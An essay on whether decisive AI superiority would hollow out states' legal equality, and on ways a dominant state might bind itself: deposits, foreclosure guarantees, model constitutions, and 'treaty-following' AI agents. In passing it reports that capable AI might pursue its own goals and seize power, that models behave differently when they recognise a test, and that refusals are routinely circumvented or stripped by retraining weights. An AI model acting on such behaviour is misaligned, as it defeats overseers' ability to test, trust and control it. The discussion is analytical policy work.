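The modern ban on conquest is supposed to protect a state even when its neighbours agree to divide it. One of its clearest successes came when the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union was failing. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition authorised by the Security Council restored Kuwait's independence the following February. The Soviet Union, in its last full year, voted for the authorisation. Kuwait recovered its sovereignty because the strongest state wanted to enforce the law and no rival was willing to oppose it.

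## Would decisive AI superiority empty legal equality of meaning?

In 1991 the United States still needed Saudi bases, its allies' money and a Security Council vote to free Kuwait. A state with decisive AI superiority, if such superiority is possible, might need none of these, and legal equality could then lose most of its practical support. Whether legal equality would also be empty depends on which of several meanings of "empty" is used.

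### What decisive superiority would be

The AI literature usually calls decisive superiority a "decisive strategic advantage." Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define this as the ability to secure preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state that could win any war but still had to compromise on trade would not meet this definition, and neither would one whose rivals caught up within five years. Under Pimpale's less demanding standard in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state has the advantage once it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

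*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a strategic monopoly, which would let one state reshape world affairs on its own terms, from dominance below the nuclear level. A state with only sub-nuclear dominance could defeat others in cyberspace or conventional war but could not safely threaten the survival of a nuclear power. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the other 184 UN members would have little protection against even sub-nuclear dominance beyond a nuclear ally's promise to defend them.

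Most accounts of how a state might gain such a lead begin with rapid growth. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research, because each model would help build a better one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that AI turns capital into labour, so a government could enlarge its workforce by buying chips.

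The leading state could then use its growing capacity to design new weapons, or to run cyber operations that stop an enemy from retaliating. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes extremely effective persuasion and economic advantage as non-violent ways to prevail. A state that prevailed this way might never break the ban on force, and much of its persuasion would probably comply with the rule on non-intervention. The paper warns that very capable AI systems may have goals of their own and seize power, in which case no state would have the advantage.

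### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to all these plans. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI could give a state a decisive military advantage only if it stopped nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. These threats depend on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could still hit back.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they expect these forces to survive because every way of defeating them would be extremely hard. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut communications between its leaders and its forces, or shoot down the missiles it launched in reply. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is nearly useless, and they are so quiet that they sometimes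 collide with one another. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to destroy even one could be fatal for the attacker.

Cutting communications might not be enough either, because British submarines carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the country. An attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real targets, since a realistic test could look like the start of a war. And the defender can respond cheaply, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts RAND researcher Edward Geist's broader argument that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching.

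Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the main obstacle is cost. Radar satellites could detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites could find some submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Such systems are very expensive, but much of the expense is engineering and paperwork that AI could automate by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale illustrates the point with missile defence. Suppose a new missile costs the defender $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs the attacker $10 million. If the defender adds 1,000 missiles for $1 billion, the attacker must spend $10 billion to counter them, at one interceptor per missile. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the attacker needs to spend only $100 million, and the defender can no longer protect itself by building more missiles.

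However, the example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, while Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and leave the two sides roughly even. The example also assumes that the defender's costs don't fall at all, which is unlikely if good open-weight models remain only months behind the best closed ones.

For the same reason, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the leader in a close race would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that still had today's systems, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind.

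The doubters' case is weakest if progress is sudden. Winter-Levy says the crucial question is whether AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of ordinary progress, well within the about four decades that navies design submarines to serve.

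Some gains would also be easy to hide. A rival could see thousands of new satellites but might not notice that an intelligence agency had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

Little evidence exists that could settle the dispute. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds that it is too early in militaries' use of AI in nuclear systems for an empirical assessment. He also sets aside artificial general intelligence, which believers in decisive superiority mostly have in mind. Patell and Guest call the proposed capabilities speculative and cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, which concludes that even if only one state had powerful AI, it would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage.

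One state seems unlikely to gain decisive superiority over all nuclear powers if AI improves gradually and rivals stay close, but it could do so after a sudden or well-hidden advance. Rivals might also sabotage a state that seemed about to gain such superiority, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Dominance below the nuclear level is easier to imagine, and for most countries it would be nearly as serious.

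### The argument that equality would be empty

Suppose that some state did gain decisive superiority. The argument that legal equality would then be empty has four steps:

1. Legal equality matters to a weak state only through what it makes stronger states do or pay.
2. Stronger states respect it because rivals, coalitions and deterrence make violations costly, and because they need other states' cooperation.
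3. Decisive AI superiority removes these costs and this need.
4. Equality would therefore survive in words only.

Unlike Oppenheim's argument about the balance of power, which concerned whether international law could exist at all, this argument concerns whether equality would still be worth having. It has obvious force, because even a government that values long-term gains can profit from breaking any rule that stands in its way if it faces no penalty.

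The claim that superiority removes the costs is true almost by definition, because a state that still had to give way to a coalition could not secure its preferred outcomes against all others. The claims about why equality matters and why strong states respect it are more doubtful.

"Empty" also has at least three meanings. Equality could stop being effective, so that states no longer obeyed the rules that express it. It could stop being useful to weak states. Or it could stop being valid, so that a weak state would be wrong to claim it was an equal. Equality could remain valid without being effective or useful, just as a debt can be valid even if the debtor is too powerful to sue and it is of little use to the creditor.

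In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Hans Kelsen held that a rule stays valid when people sometimes break it, but that a whole legal order is valid only if its subjects by and large obey it. He also held that a single rule can lapse if nobody obeys or applies it for long enough.

If one state ignored other states' rights while the remaining 192 UN members went on respecting one another's borders, treaties and diplomats, international law would still be effective by and large, and so would meet this condition. Legal equality would remain valid, even against the state that ignored it. International law would fail the condition if the superior state issued its own commands and the others generally obeyed those instead. Kelsen would then probably have concluded that a different legal order had replaced international law.

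Kelsen regarded sanctions as essential to law, and he thought international law left them mostly to the injured states, through reprisals or war. But in his view, authorising a sanction was enough to make a rule legal, even if the injured state was too weak to carry the sanction out.

### The Baltic states from 1940 to 1991

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in August after rigged elections. The United States refused to recognise the annexation, froze the three countries' assets so that Moscow could not claim them, and let their diplomats stay. Many other Western governments also withheld full legal recognition, though Sweden accepted the annexation early and Australia did so briefly in the 1970s.

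For half a century this legal status gave people in the Baltic states almost no protection. In March 1949 alone, the Soviet authorities deported about 90,000 of them to Siberia and other remote regions. Britain never formally recognised the annexation, but in 1967 it sold the Baltic gold it held and used the money to settle British claims against the Soviet Union.

The claim became useful again when Soviet power failed, and it had large practical consequences, some of them harsh. The three countries presented their independence in 1990 and 1991 as the restoration of existing states rather than the creation of new ones. They refused to take on a share of the Soviet debt, and Britain replaced the gold. Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the annexation and to their descendants, which left hundreds of thousands of Soviet-era settlers without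 it.

The Baltic case is good evidence that a state's claim to equality can stay valid for decades without being effective, but much weaker evidence that the claim would be useful under decisive AI superiority. The Baltic claim survived partly because the Soviet Union had a powerful rival that was willing to keep supporting it, and it became effective again because the Soviet Union collapsed. A state with decisive superiority would have no such rival and, by definition, would not be about to collapse.

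### Microstates without the power to punish

Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868, and Tuvalu has never had one. Neither could retaliate against a great power, yet both are independent. So a weak state can benefit from legal equality without being able to retaliate.

When a weak state cannot punish an invasion, other states may still do so. France could occupy Monaco in an afternoon, but this would alarm its European partners and damage its standing at the UN. France would also gain very little and would have to govern Monaco afterwards. Decisive AI superiority would remove the penalty but would not create a motive, so a dominant state might leave Monaco alone simply because it wanted nothing there.

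Monaco's history suggests that a state with this kind of independence can keep its legal status but still have to give way to a stronger neighbour. Under a treaty of 1918, Monaco had to exercise its sovereignty in line with France's political, military and economic interests. In October 1962, when French citizens were using Monaco to avoid tax, President Charles de Gaulle put customs posts on its border. The following year Monaco agreed that most French citizens living there would pay French income tax. It remained a state and joined the UN in 1993, while the 1918 treaty was still in force.

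Even so, legal equality was useful to Monaco. It could make its own laws on most subjects, and its vote at the UN counted as much as France's. But it kept these advantages partly because France had no strong reason to take them. The inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, by comparison, lost their homes when the United States wanted a military base there. The anticolonial leaders Adom Getachew studies would not have called Monaco's position freedom from domination, because it lasts only while a stronger neighbour has no reason to end it.

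The microstates' position would probably change least under decisive AI superiority, since they already lack the means to resist. Middle powers such as Brazil, Poland and Indonesia would lose more, because if a great power ignores them now, they can retaliate by closing a market, denying it a base or joining its rivals.

Legal equality could also remain useful among the weaker states. Tuvalu would still want the governments of foreign fishing fleets to accept its rights at sea, and it could rely on those rights as long as the superior state did not object.

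### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States alone had the atomic bomb, yet it did not come close to ruling the world. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin, which the United States then supplied by air. The United States also began giving western Europe aid that came to about $13 billion, in part to secure cooperation it could not command.

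This shows that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon may still risk losses if it forces its will on others. It is less clear that the United States was showing restraint, because its arsenal was tiny at first, with about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in reply. By Patell and Guest's definition, the United States never had a decisive advantage.

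The United States held back partly out of weakness, but Winter-Levy points out that its leaders also did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. If he is right, the argument overlooks the wishes of a strong state's own leaders and citizens as a reason to respect equality. Decisive AI superiority would not automatically remove those wishes, but an election can change them, and weak states have no legal means of preserving them.

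### When does dependence end independence?

The law has dealt with extreme economic dependence before. In March 1931, Germany and Austria planned a customs union. A peace treaty after the First World War had barred Austria from giving up its independence without the consent of the League of Nations Council, largely to keep it from joining Germany. In a 1922 protocol, Austria had also promised not to threaten its economic independence by giving any state exclusive advantages.

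The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931) found, by eight votes to seven, that the union would have broken the 1922 promise. Anthony Eden, a British minister, told the House of Commons that the two governments had dropped the plan two days before the ruling (Hansard, 1931).

The court took Austria's independence to mean that it kept the "sole right of decision in all matters economic, political, financial or other". Austria would formally still have signed and ratified its own trade treaties, but the court took into account that it would have negotiated them jointly with Germany as far as possible, and that neither country could have ratified without the other. Even so, the court did not think that joining the union would in itself end Austria's independence, partly because Austria could give notice to leave after three years.

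The *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, the Italian judge, reached the same result for different reasons. He held that a state loses its independence only if it comes under another state's legal authority. Neither factual dependence nor treaty obligations, "however extensive and burdensome", are enough. But Austria had a special duty not to endanger its independence. The customs union endangered that independence, even though its terms were perfectly equal, because Germany's economy was much larger and many people in both countries wanted political union. A similar union with Czechoslovakia would probably have raised no difficulty.

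Anzilotti put little trust in Austria's right to withdraw, because he thought social forces would be stronger than a treaty clause. The same doubt applies to a government that has the legal right to cancel its contracts for foreign AI but could not run its hospitals or collect taxes afterwards.

Few states today have a duty like Austria's. Under Anzilotti's general definition, a country whose ministries and army all relied on one foreign power's AI would still be independent as long as that power had no legal right to give it orders.

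James Crawford, an Australian jurist who later sat on the International Court of Justice, used a stricter test in *The Creation of States in International Law*. He distinguished formal independence from actual independence, meaning some minimum of real governing power. A state lacks actual independence if foreign control systematically and permanently overrides its decisions on a wide range of important matters. Being small or relying on an ally isn't enough to make a state lack it. His examples of states without actual independence include Manchukuo, which Japan set up in Manchuria in 1932 and ran through Japanese officials.

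Decisive AI superiority could meet this test if the superior state used it fully, because that state's control would then extend to every important matter and last indefinitely. The mere ability to control others would not meet it. In the worst case, then, lawyers would have grounds to doubt that a weak state was still a state, which is a more serious problem than having a legal status worth little.

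Crawford was more willing to deny statehood to a new entity like Manchukuo than to an established state. He presumed that an existing state continues, especially when another has taken control of it unlawfully, as the Soviet Union did in the Baltic. Oddly, a state that resisted a rival with far superior AI and lost might therefore keep a clearer claim to independence than one that gradually signed away control over its decisions.

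### How far AI differs from earlier inequality

Writers on AI stress the difference in speed most. Other European states needed more than twenty years and seven coalitions to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France, but they could lose several wars and try again. If an AI lead became decisive within months, weaker states might have no time to form a coalition. But speed alone is a difference of degree, and governments are slow to put new technology to use. Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and political approval to lag well behind any technical breakthrough.

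AI superiority would also be broader than earlier advantages mostly in degree. AI serves many purposes, but nineteenth-century Britain led in finance, shipping, manufacturing and naval power at the same time. Other states still combined against it on some questions and ignored it on others.

Concealment could matter more, because a coalition can't form against an advantage that nobody has noticed. The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test within days, from radioactive particles in air samples. An advance in AI might leave no equivalent trace. Other states would probably notice a large data centre, but they could easily miss a better algorithm running inside it.

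One reason for dominant states to obey international law, identified by Nico Krisch, is that rules can preserve their preferences after their power declines. This reason would be weaker for a state that expected to remain dominant indefinitely. No state has yet had good grounds for that expectation, and a state that held it might well be mistaken.

The largest difference would be how much the dominant state needs other people's labour and consent. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million Indians, and Indian soldiers, police and clerks did most of the work. An empire of this kind becomes very hard to run when enough people refuse to cooperate. Winter-Levy notes that superior technology did not solve this problem for the United States in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

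If AI could staff the offices, watch the population and eventually supply the police, a dominant state could do without much of this cooperation. Its dominance would then differ in kind from earlier cases, because dependence on the ruled has limited even rulers who had no foreign rival. A government that needed fewer soldiers and taxpayers might also have less reason to listen to its own citizens, and domestic opinion was one of the restraints on the United States after 1945.

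AI is still far from this point. The leading state still needs foreign suppliers, and physically controlling a foreign country would take a great many robots or soldiers. For now, the gap in AI is an extreme case of an old kind of inequality, though it could become a new kind.

If one state gained decisive AI superiority, the four-step argument would be largely right that legal equality is ineffective and of little use against that state. Weak states could count on the superior state to respect their equality only when it wanted nothing from them or when its own people insisted. The argument would still be wrong that legal equality is no longer valid law, unless the other states also stopped treating one another as equals and took orders from the superior state.

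### Signs of a change

Several observations could show which way things are moving.

| Question | Signs that equality is becoming empty | Signs that it still has force |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals keep up? | The leader's best models, including unreleased ones, move years ahead | Rivals match each major advance within months |
| Can nuclear powers retaliate? | They rush to add warheads and put forces on higher alert because they no longer trust their submarines | They keep patrols and alert levels roughly as they are |
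| Does the leader need other states? | It makes its own chips and manages without foreign bases and staff | It keeps negotiating with suppliers and hosts |
| How do weaker states behave? | They drop lawsuits and laws without getting anything in return | They sue, refuse and vote against the leader, and sometimes gain by it |

Some of these signs could mislead. A nuclear power may leave its submarines on their usual patrols because it has not noticed that a rival can now find them. Pruet and colleagues want AI developers to give governments better information on questions such as how fast AI will speed up military research and how quickly others will gain the same capabilities. Fear can also make governments act as they would if another state had real superiority. No government took the American seizure of Venezuela's president to the General Assembly in January 2026, although the United States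 had no decisive advantage in AI.

Strong states' willingness to pay for legal security is easier to interpret. In the Chagos treaty, Britain agreed to pay Mauritius every year, largely to secure its legal position on a base it already controlled, even though Mauritius could not have taken the island by force. A great power that expected that no one could ever hold it to the law would have little reason to make such an offer.

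## Can a dominant state bind itself to respect others' sovereignty?

A state on its way to dominance has good reason to promise to respect other states' sovereignty, because its rivals might otherwise attack while they still can. A state can make such a promise legally binding just by announcing it in public. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself in this way to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Keeping the promise is harder, because a rising state makes it while others can still punish a breach but must keep it when they have little ability to do so.

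Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could credibly promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made that easy. They call this policy restraint. They leave open whether decisive AI superiority is possible, because fear of it might be enough to start a war. They base their case for restraint on American self-interest, since a war with a near-equal would do enormous harm even to the winner.

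They identify two obstacles to keeping such a promise. In a "power shift," the state grows stronger, and the gains from breaking the promise may come to outweigh any penalty. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States today, but might matter little to an economy that AI had made many times larger. In a "type shift," the state's leaders and aims change. A government that made the promise sincerely can lose an election, and even the same leaders may want more once they can get it.

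### Penalties, payments and deposits

The simplest method is to attach penalties to breaking the promise, which international relations scholars call tying one's hands. A president who breaks a public promise of restraint risks punishment from voters and a loss of trust abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile government, especially if the United States gained by it. A dominant state would also need foreign trust less.

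Congress could make any first strike politically harder at home by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. But a requirement worded like a 2014 bill could miss attacks by AI systems. The bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI attack could be over in hours and involve no soldiers.

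Another method is for the leading state to make a large sacrifice up front, such as giving money away, to prove its good intentions. Patell and Guest use algebra in their appendices to explain why this fails, but the reason is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a rival will start a preventive war unless the leading state makes the sacrifice. The war would leave the leader worse off by 20. Dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

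| Up-front cost | Restrained government pays | Aggressive government pays, then dominates | Either refuses, and the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −15 | 85 | −20 |
| 25 | −25 | 75 | −20 |
| 125 | −125 | −25 | −20 |

At a cost of 15, both governments do better by paying, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind it faces. At 25, the restrained government would rather fight, but the aggressive one still pays. The aggressive government would pay up to 120, far more than a restrained government ever would. Spreading the cost over many years, as with the upkeep of a foreign base, doesn't help, because the state pays whether or not it keeps its word.

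A refundable deposit works better. The leader gets its money back only if it keeps the promise, so a restrained government loses nothing. A deposit of 100 removes an aggressive government's gain from breaking the promise, but if AI later raises the value of dominance to 1,000, the same deposit no longer deters anyone. The deposit can also fail if a restrained government might later turn aggressive. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from war and 200 from losing its sovereignty. If the deposit is too small to stop an aggressive government, the rival will hold back from war only if it thinks the chance of a restrained government turning aggressive is 10% or less.

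Hostile states have used deposits before. In the 1981 settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, Iran set aside $1 billion to pay successful American claimants and agreed to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips, rather than money, in a country it does not control. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its promise, and the host country could seize or destroy them if it did not.

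This deposit would never have to be returned, so the United States could not wait to get it back before attacking. But it might take the chips by force. The host could guard against this by destroying them at the first sign of an attack on anyone, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once. The more basic difficulty is making the deposit large enough to deter an attack. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. This is an imperfect test because Russia probably did not expect to lose access to so much, but it suggests that even an enormous forfeit may not outweigh a government's territorial aims.

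### Making abuse impossible

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, measures that would remove a state's option to attack. One is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner might trigger it by faking an attack, and an enemy might keep it from firing by hiding a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these stop unauthorised officers, not governments, from firing them.

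A related idea is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a legal version. If a participant reported serious non-compliance to the Security Council, UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. But the penalty applied only to Iran, the weaker party, and the United States faced no automatic penalty when it abandoned the agreement in 2018.

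Patell and Guest admit that their most ambitious proposals go far beyond what American officials would now accept. They think more modest measures could still work in combination, because a rival would probably be unsure whether the United States could gain a decisive advantage, whether it would abuse one, and how long the advantage would last. Reassurance would then only have to make the rival somewhat more confident. This is plausible for a cautious nuclear power, but less comforting to a country whose safety depends on the United States keeping its promise.

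### What the published rules for AI models say

A dominant state that relied on AI for its military and intelligence work could also try to restrain itself through the AI. Developers publish documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want their models to behave, and train the models accordingly. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for sovereignty to these documents. Even an easily changed clause would send a signal, and a clause that nobody could remove would make the models useless for attacking other states.

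The published documents offer only indirect protection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists principles for all uses of its models that rule out helping with serious violence, such as war crimes, genocide and the creation of nuclear or cyber weapons. These principles do not include respect for sovereignty, which an invasion can violate without involving a war crime. Another rule requires models to operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. For an official in Washington, that would primarily be American law.

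One of OpenAI's firmer rules does protect foreign electorates, though probably not by design. The rule bars models from helping to manipulate the political views of particular groups, and one example it says to refuse is a request for posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young people in Great Britain. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 version concern teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own abilities, among other things, but not relations between states.

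Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer. It instructs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks (quoted in Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). This could cover the subjugation of a foreign country, but that depends largely on what counts as illegitimate, and a government that attacks another usually offers a legal justification.

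The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company told *Time* that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. Abiri notes that in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the limits on military use came from a contract. According to several news reports he cites, the military kept using Claude to help identify targets in Iran even after the government had banned it. The published rules may therefore not apply to the models most likely to be used against another state.

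Developers can also rewrite these documents. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly too early to make Anthropic's constitution hard to amend, because the company will need to correct mistakes. That is sensible, but it means a foreign government cannot rely on today's text. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) warns that calling such a document a constitution can obscure who has power over the AI's behaviour. A sovereignty clause could bind the American state only if American law supported it, for example by requiring a public procedure for changing the clause and audits of any model that lacked it.

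### AI that follows treaties

The rule could come from a treaty instead of a company. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey the governments using them except when an order would break a designated treaty. Suppose two states agree not to attack each other's power grids, and an official in one tells an agent to disable a dam in the other. The agent would find the relevant clause and consider whether it covers dams, perhaps by checking the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the risk that the order would breach the treaty, and refuse if that risk was above an agreed limit.

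Governments have always depended on people to carry out unlawful orders, and some of those people refuse, leak or worry about prosecution. An AI agent trained only to be loyal would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Treaty-following agents would address this danger by restoring some of the resistance that a dominant state avoids when it replaces officials and soldiers with AI.

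They might also make promises to weaker states more durable. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a lagging state has little reason to believe an offer to share the benefits of AI later, because the leader could withdraw it once the gap had grown. Withdrawing would be harder if the leader's own agents refused to help break the agreement.

However, much of the law on sovereignty depends on disputed facts and interpretations, as the arguments over Venezuela and Iran showed. An AI agent that accepted its own government's reading of the UN Charter would not restrain that government, and a military would probably never use an agent that rejected it. A narrow treaty that bans specific acts, such as attacks on power grids, and has its own tribunal seems much more workable than a general instruction to respect sovereignty.

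Existing AI treaties offer little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention, which contains no obligations aimed specifically at general-purpose models and does not cover national defence.

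### Training, inspection and successors

Both proposals assume that developers can make a model follow a rule reliably, even under pressure from its own government, but developers cannot yet do this. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully reflect its specification, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls a "north star". Users regularly find ways around refusals, and some models have behaved differently when they recognised a test.

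*Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether a model can really reflect on the law and decide to refuse, as following a treaty requires. The evidence is mixed. In 2025, anonymous AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition for students earned average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In experiments by the lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary law. But when pressed on how they had reached their own answers, they turned out to have relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by charities. Models have improved since, but an inspector still cannot assume that a model's written reasoning is what produced its decision.

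Even if a state's model were perfectly obedient, the state would have to convince outsiders of this. A rival would need to know that the model it inspected was the one in use and that nobody had retrained it afterwards, since anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove many of its refusals. The rival would also need to know that the state had no hidden model, and checking this might require tracking most of the computing capacity in the United States. Few governments would allow that, particularly if inspectors could also learn how to build better AI.

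A safe model could also contribute to unsafe inventions. Its research on materials or sensors may lead to a weapon that works without any AI. Models also increasingly help build their successors, so a guarantee that covered only the current generation would soon be out of date. Patell and Guest discuss a rule under which each model would refuse to help develop another unless the new one had the same guarantee. Such a rule would be very hard to correct if it were badly written, and a government could use the same technique to make a malicious rule permanent.

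### What small states would gain

Patell and Guest's proposals are meant to reassure states that could start a dangerous war. In the numerical example, an aggressive leader accepts a binding penalty because the alternative is a war in which it loses 20. If the other state is Tuvalu, it would not attack however likely it thought a betrayal was, so the leader loses nothing by refusing the penalty and has no reason to give up a gain of 100.

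Small states could still benefit from measures designed to protect other states. A missile that cannot be used to attack any state first protects Tuvalu as well as China, but one that disables itself only over China leaves Tuvalu unprotected. A treaty-following agent would protect Tuvalu only if the treaty covered all states, not just its signatories. Small states therefore have a strong interest in general wording, and they could press for it at the UN before the major powers settle on something narrower.

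But restraint in Patell and Guest's sense is a promise not to threaten a country's survival. A dominant state could keep that promise and still threaten to cut off hospitals' AI services until a government changed its laws. Even if restraint succeeded completely, it would protect other states' existence but leave them exposed to much of what the rule against intervention prohibits.

### Could middle powers impose a penalty?

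States such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany can't match American AI, but the United States needs what they make. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, advanced chips depend on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, memory from South Korea and specialised chemicals from Japan. Maas and Olasunkanmi also mention that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on AI agents meeting certain standards.

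China has shown that control of supplies can change American policy. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and other components. Under a truce a few weeks later, China suspended those controls for a year. The United States also halved one of its tariffs under the truce and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms.

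Middle powers would find this harder because they and the United States depend on each other. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources from its division in San Diego, and American pressure helped persuade the Dutch government not to let the company sell those machines to China. Many of these countries also rely on the United States for defence. Washington could offer one of them a better deal for leaving the coalition, and it has drafted a warning to partners against joining rival AI groups.

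A supply cut also works slowly, since chips already in data centres would keep running for years. It would still have an effect: if a country's stock of chips doubles every year, then after one year of a complete embargo it would have half the chips it would otherwise have had. But that would be too late against a lead that became decisive within months. Middle powers could impose a quicker penalty by supplying chips on condition that some of them go into data centres in the middle powers' own territory, where the host could switch them off. These chips would serve as the deposit Patell and Guest describe, with the coalition holding it.

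The coalition would have to act for states that had nothing to contribute. Europe's response to President Trump's demand for Greenland is a recent precedent, though Greenland had the advantage of belonging to the same kingdom as Denmark, a NATO and EU member. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed the demand. EU governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods and using their new regulation against economic coercion. Trump dropped the threat within days. European unity probably helped, but falling share prices and talks with NATO's secretary-general may have mattered as much as the threat of retaliation.

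Nobody organised a comparable response when American forces seized Venezuela's president that same month. A coalition that wanted to protect small states in general would have to agree in advance which acts, such as annexation or removing a government by force, would trigger restrictions on supplies. Otherwise its members would decide each time whether the victim was worth the sacrifice, and they would often decide that a state like Tuvalu was not.

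### American self-restraint after 1945

The political scientist John Ikenberry gives the most influential account of a dominant state binding itself. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that the winner of a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit how it uses its power. These limits make weaker states less afraid and more willing to cooperate, and the institutions may keep serving the winner after its strength declines. Ikenberry argues that the United States chose to build institutions after 1945. It joined the United Nations (with a veto), the IMF and later NATO, and these gave its partners regular opportunities to influence American policy. He thinks American democracy made these commitments more believable, because foreigners could observe its debates and lobby its officials.

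France provides good evidence for this view. In 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command and ordered American troops to leave the country, which they did within about a year. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when their governments moved out of its control.

Critics doubt that the institutions did much to restrain the United States. Randall Schweller argued in 2001 that American power and the Soviet threat better explain the post-war order. The United States needed strong allies against a rival, and treated them accordingly. It also limited its commitments. The Connally Reservation, a condition on its acceptance of the world court's jurisdiction, excluded domestic matters and let the United States decide which matters were domestic. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected president of Guatemala, a UN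 member that had far less to offer the United States than France did.

Ikenberry is right that institutions gave American allies a real say, but the contrast between France and Guatemala supports his critics' account of why the United States listened. Later events also count against his confidence that democracy makes a state's promises credible. In 2017 Ikenberry himself wrote that the United States was starting to sabotage the order it had built, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations. Democratic openness lets foreign governments foresee a change in the kind of government they are dealing with, but they have no vote to prevent it.

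A state with decisive AI superiority would need allies less than the United States did in 1945. Other states would therefore have to secure deposits, inspections and limits on its weapons while it still depended on those states.
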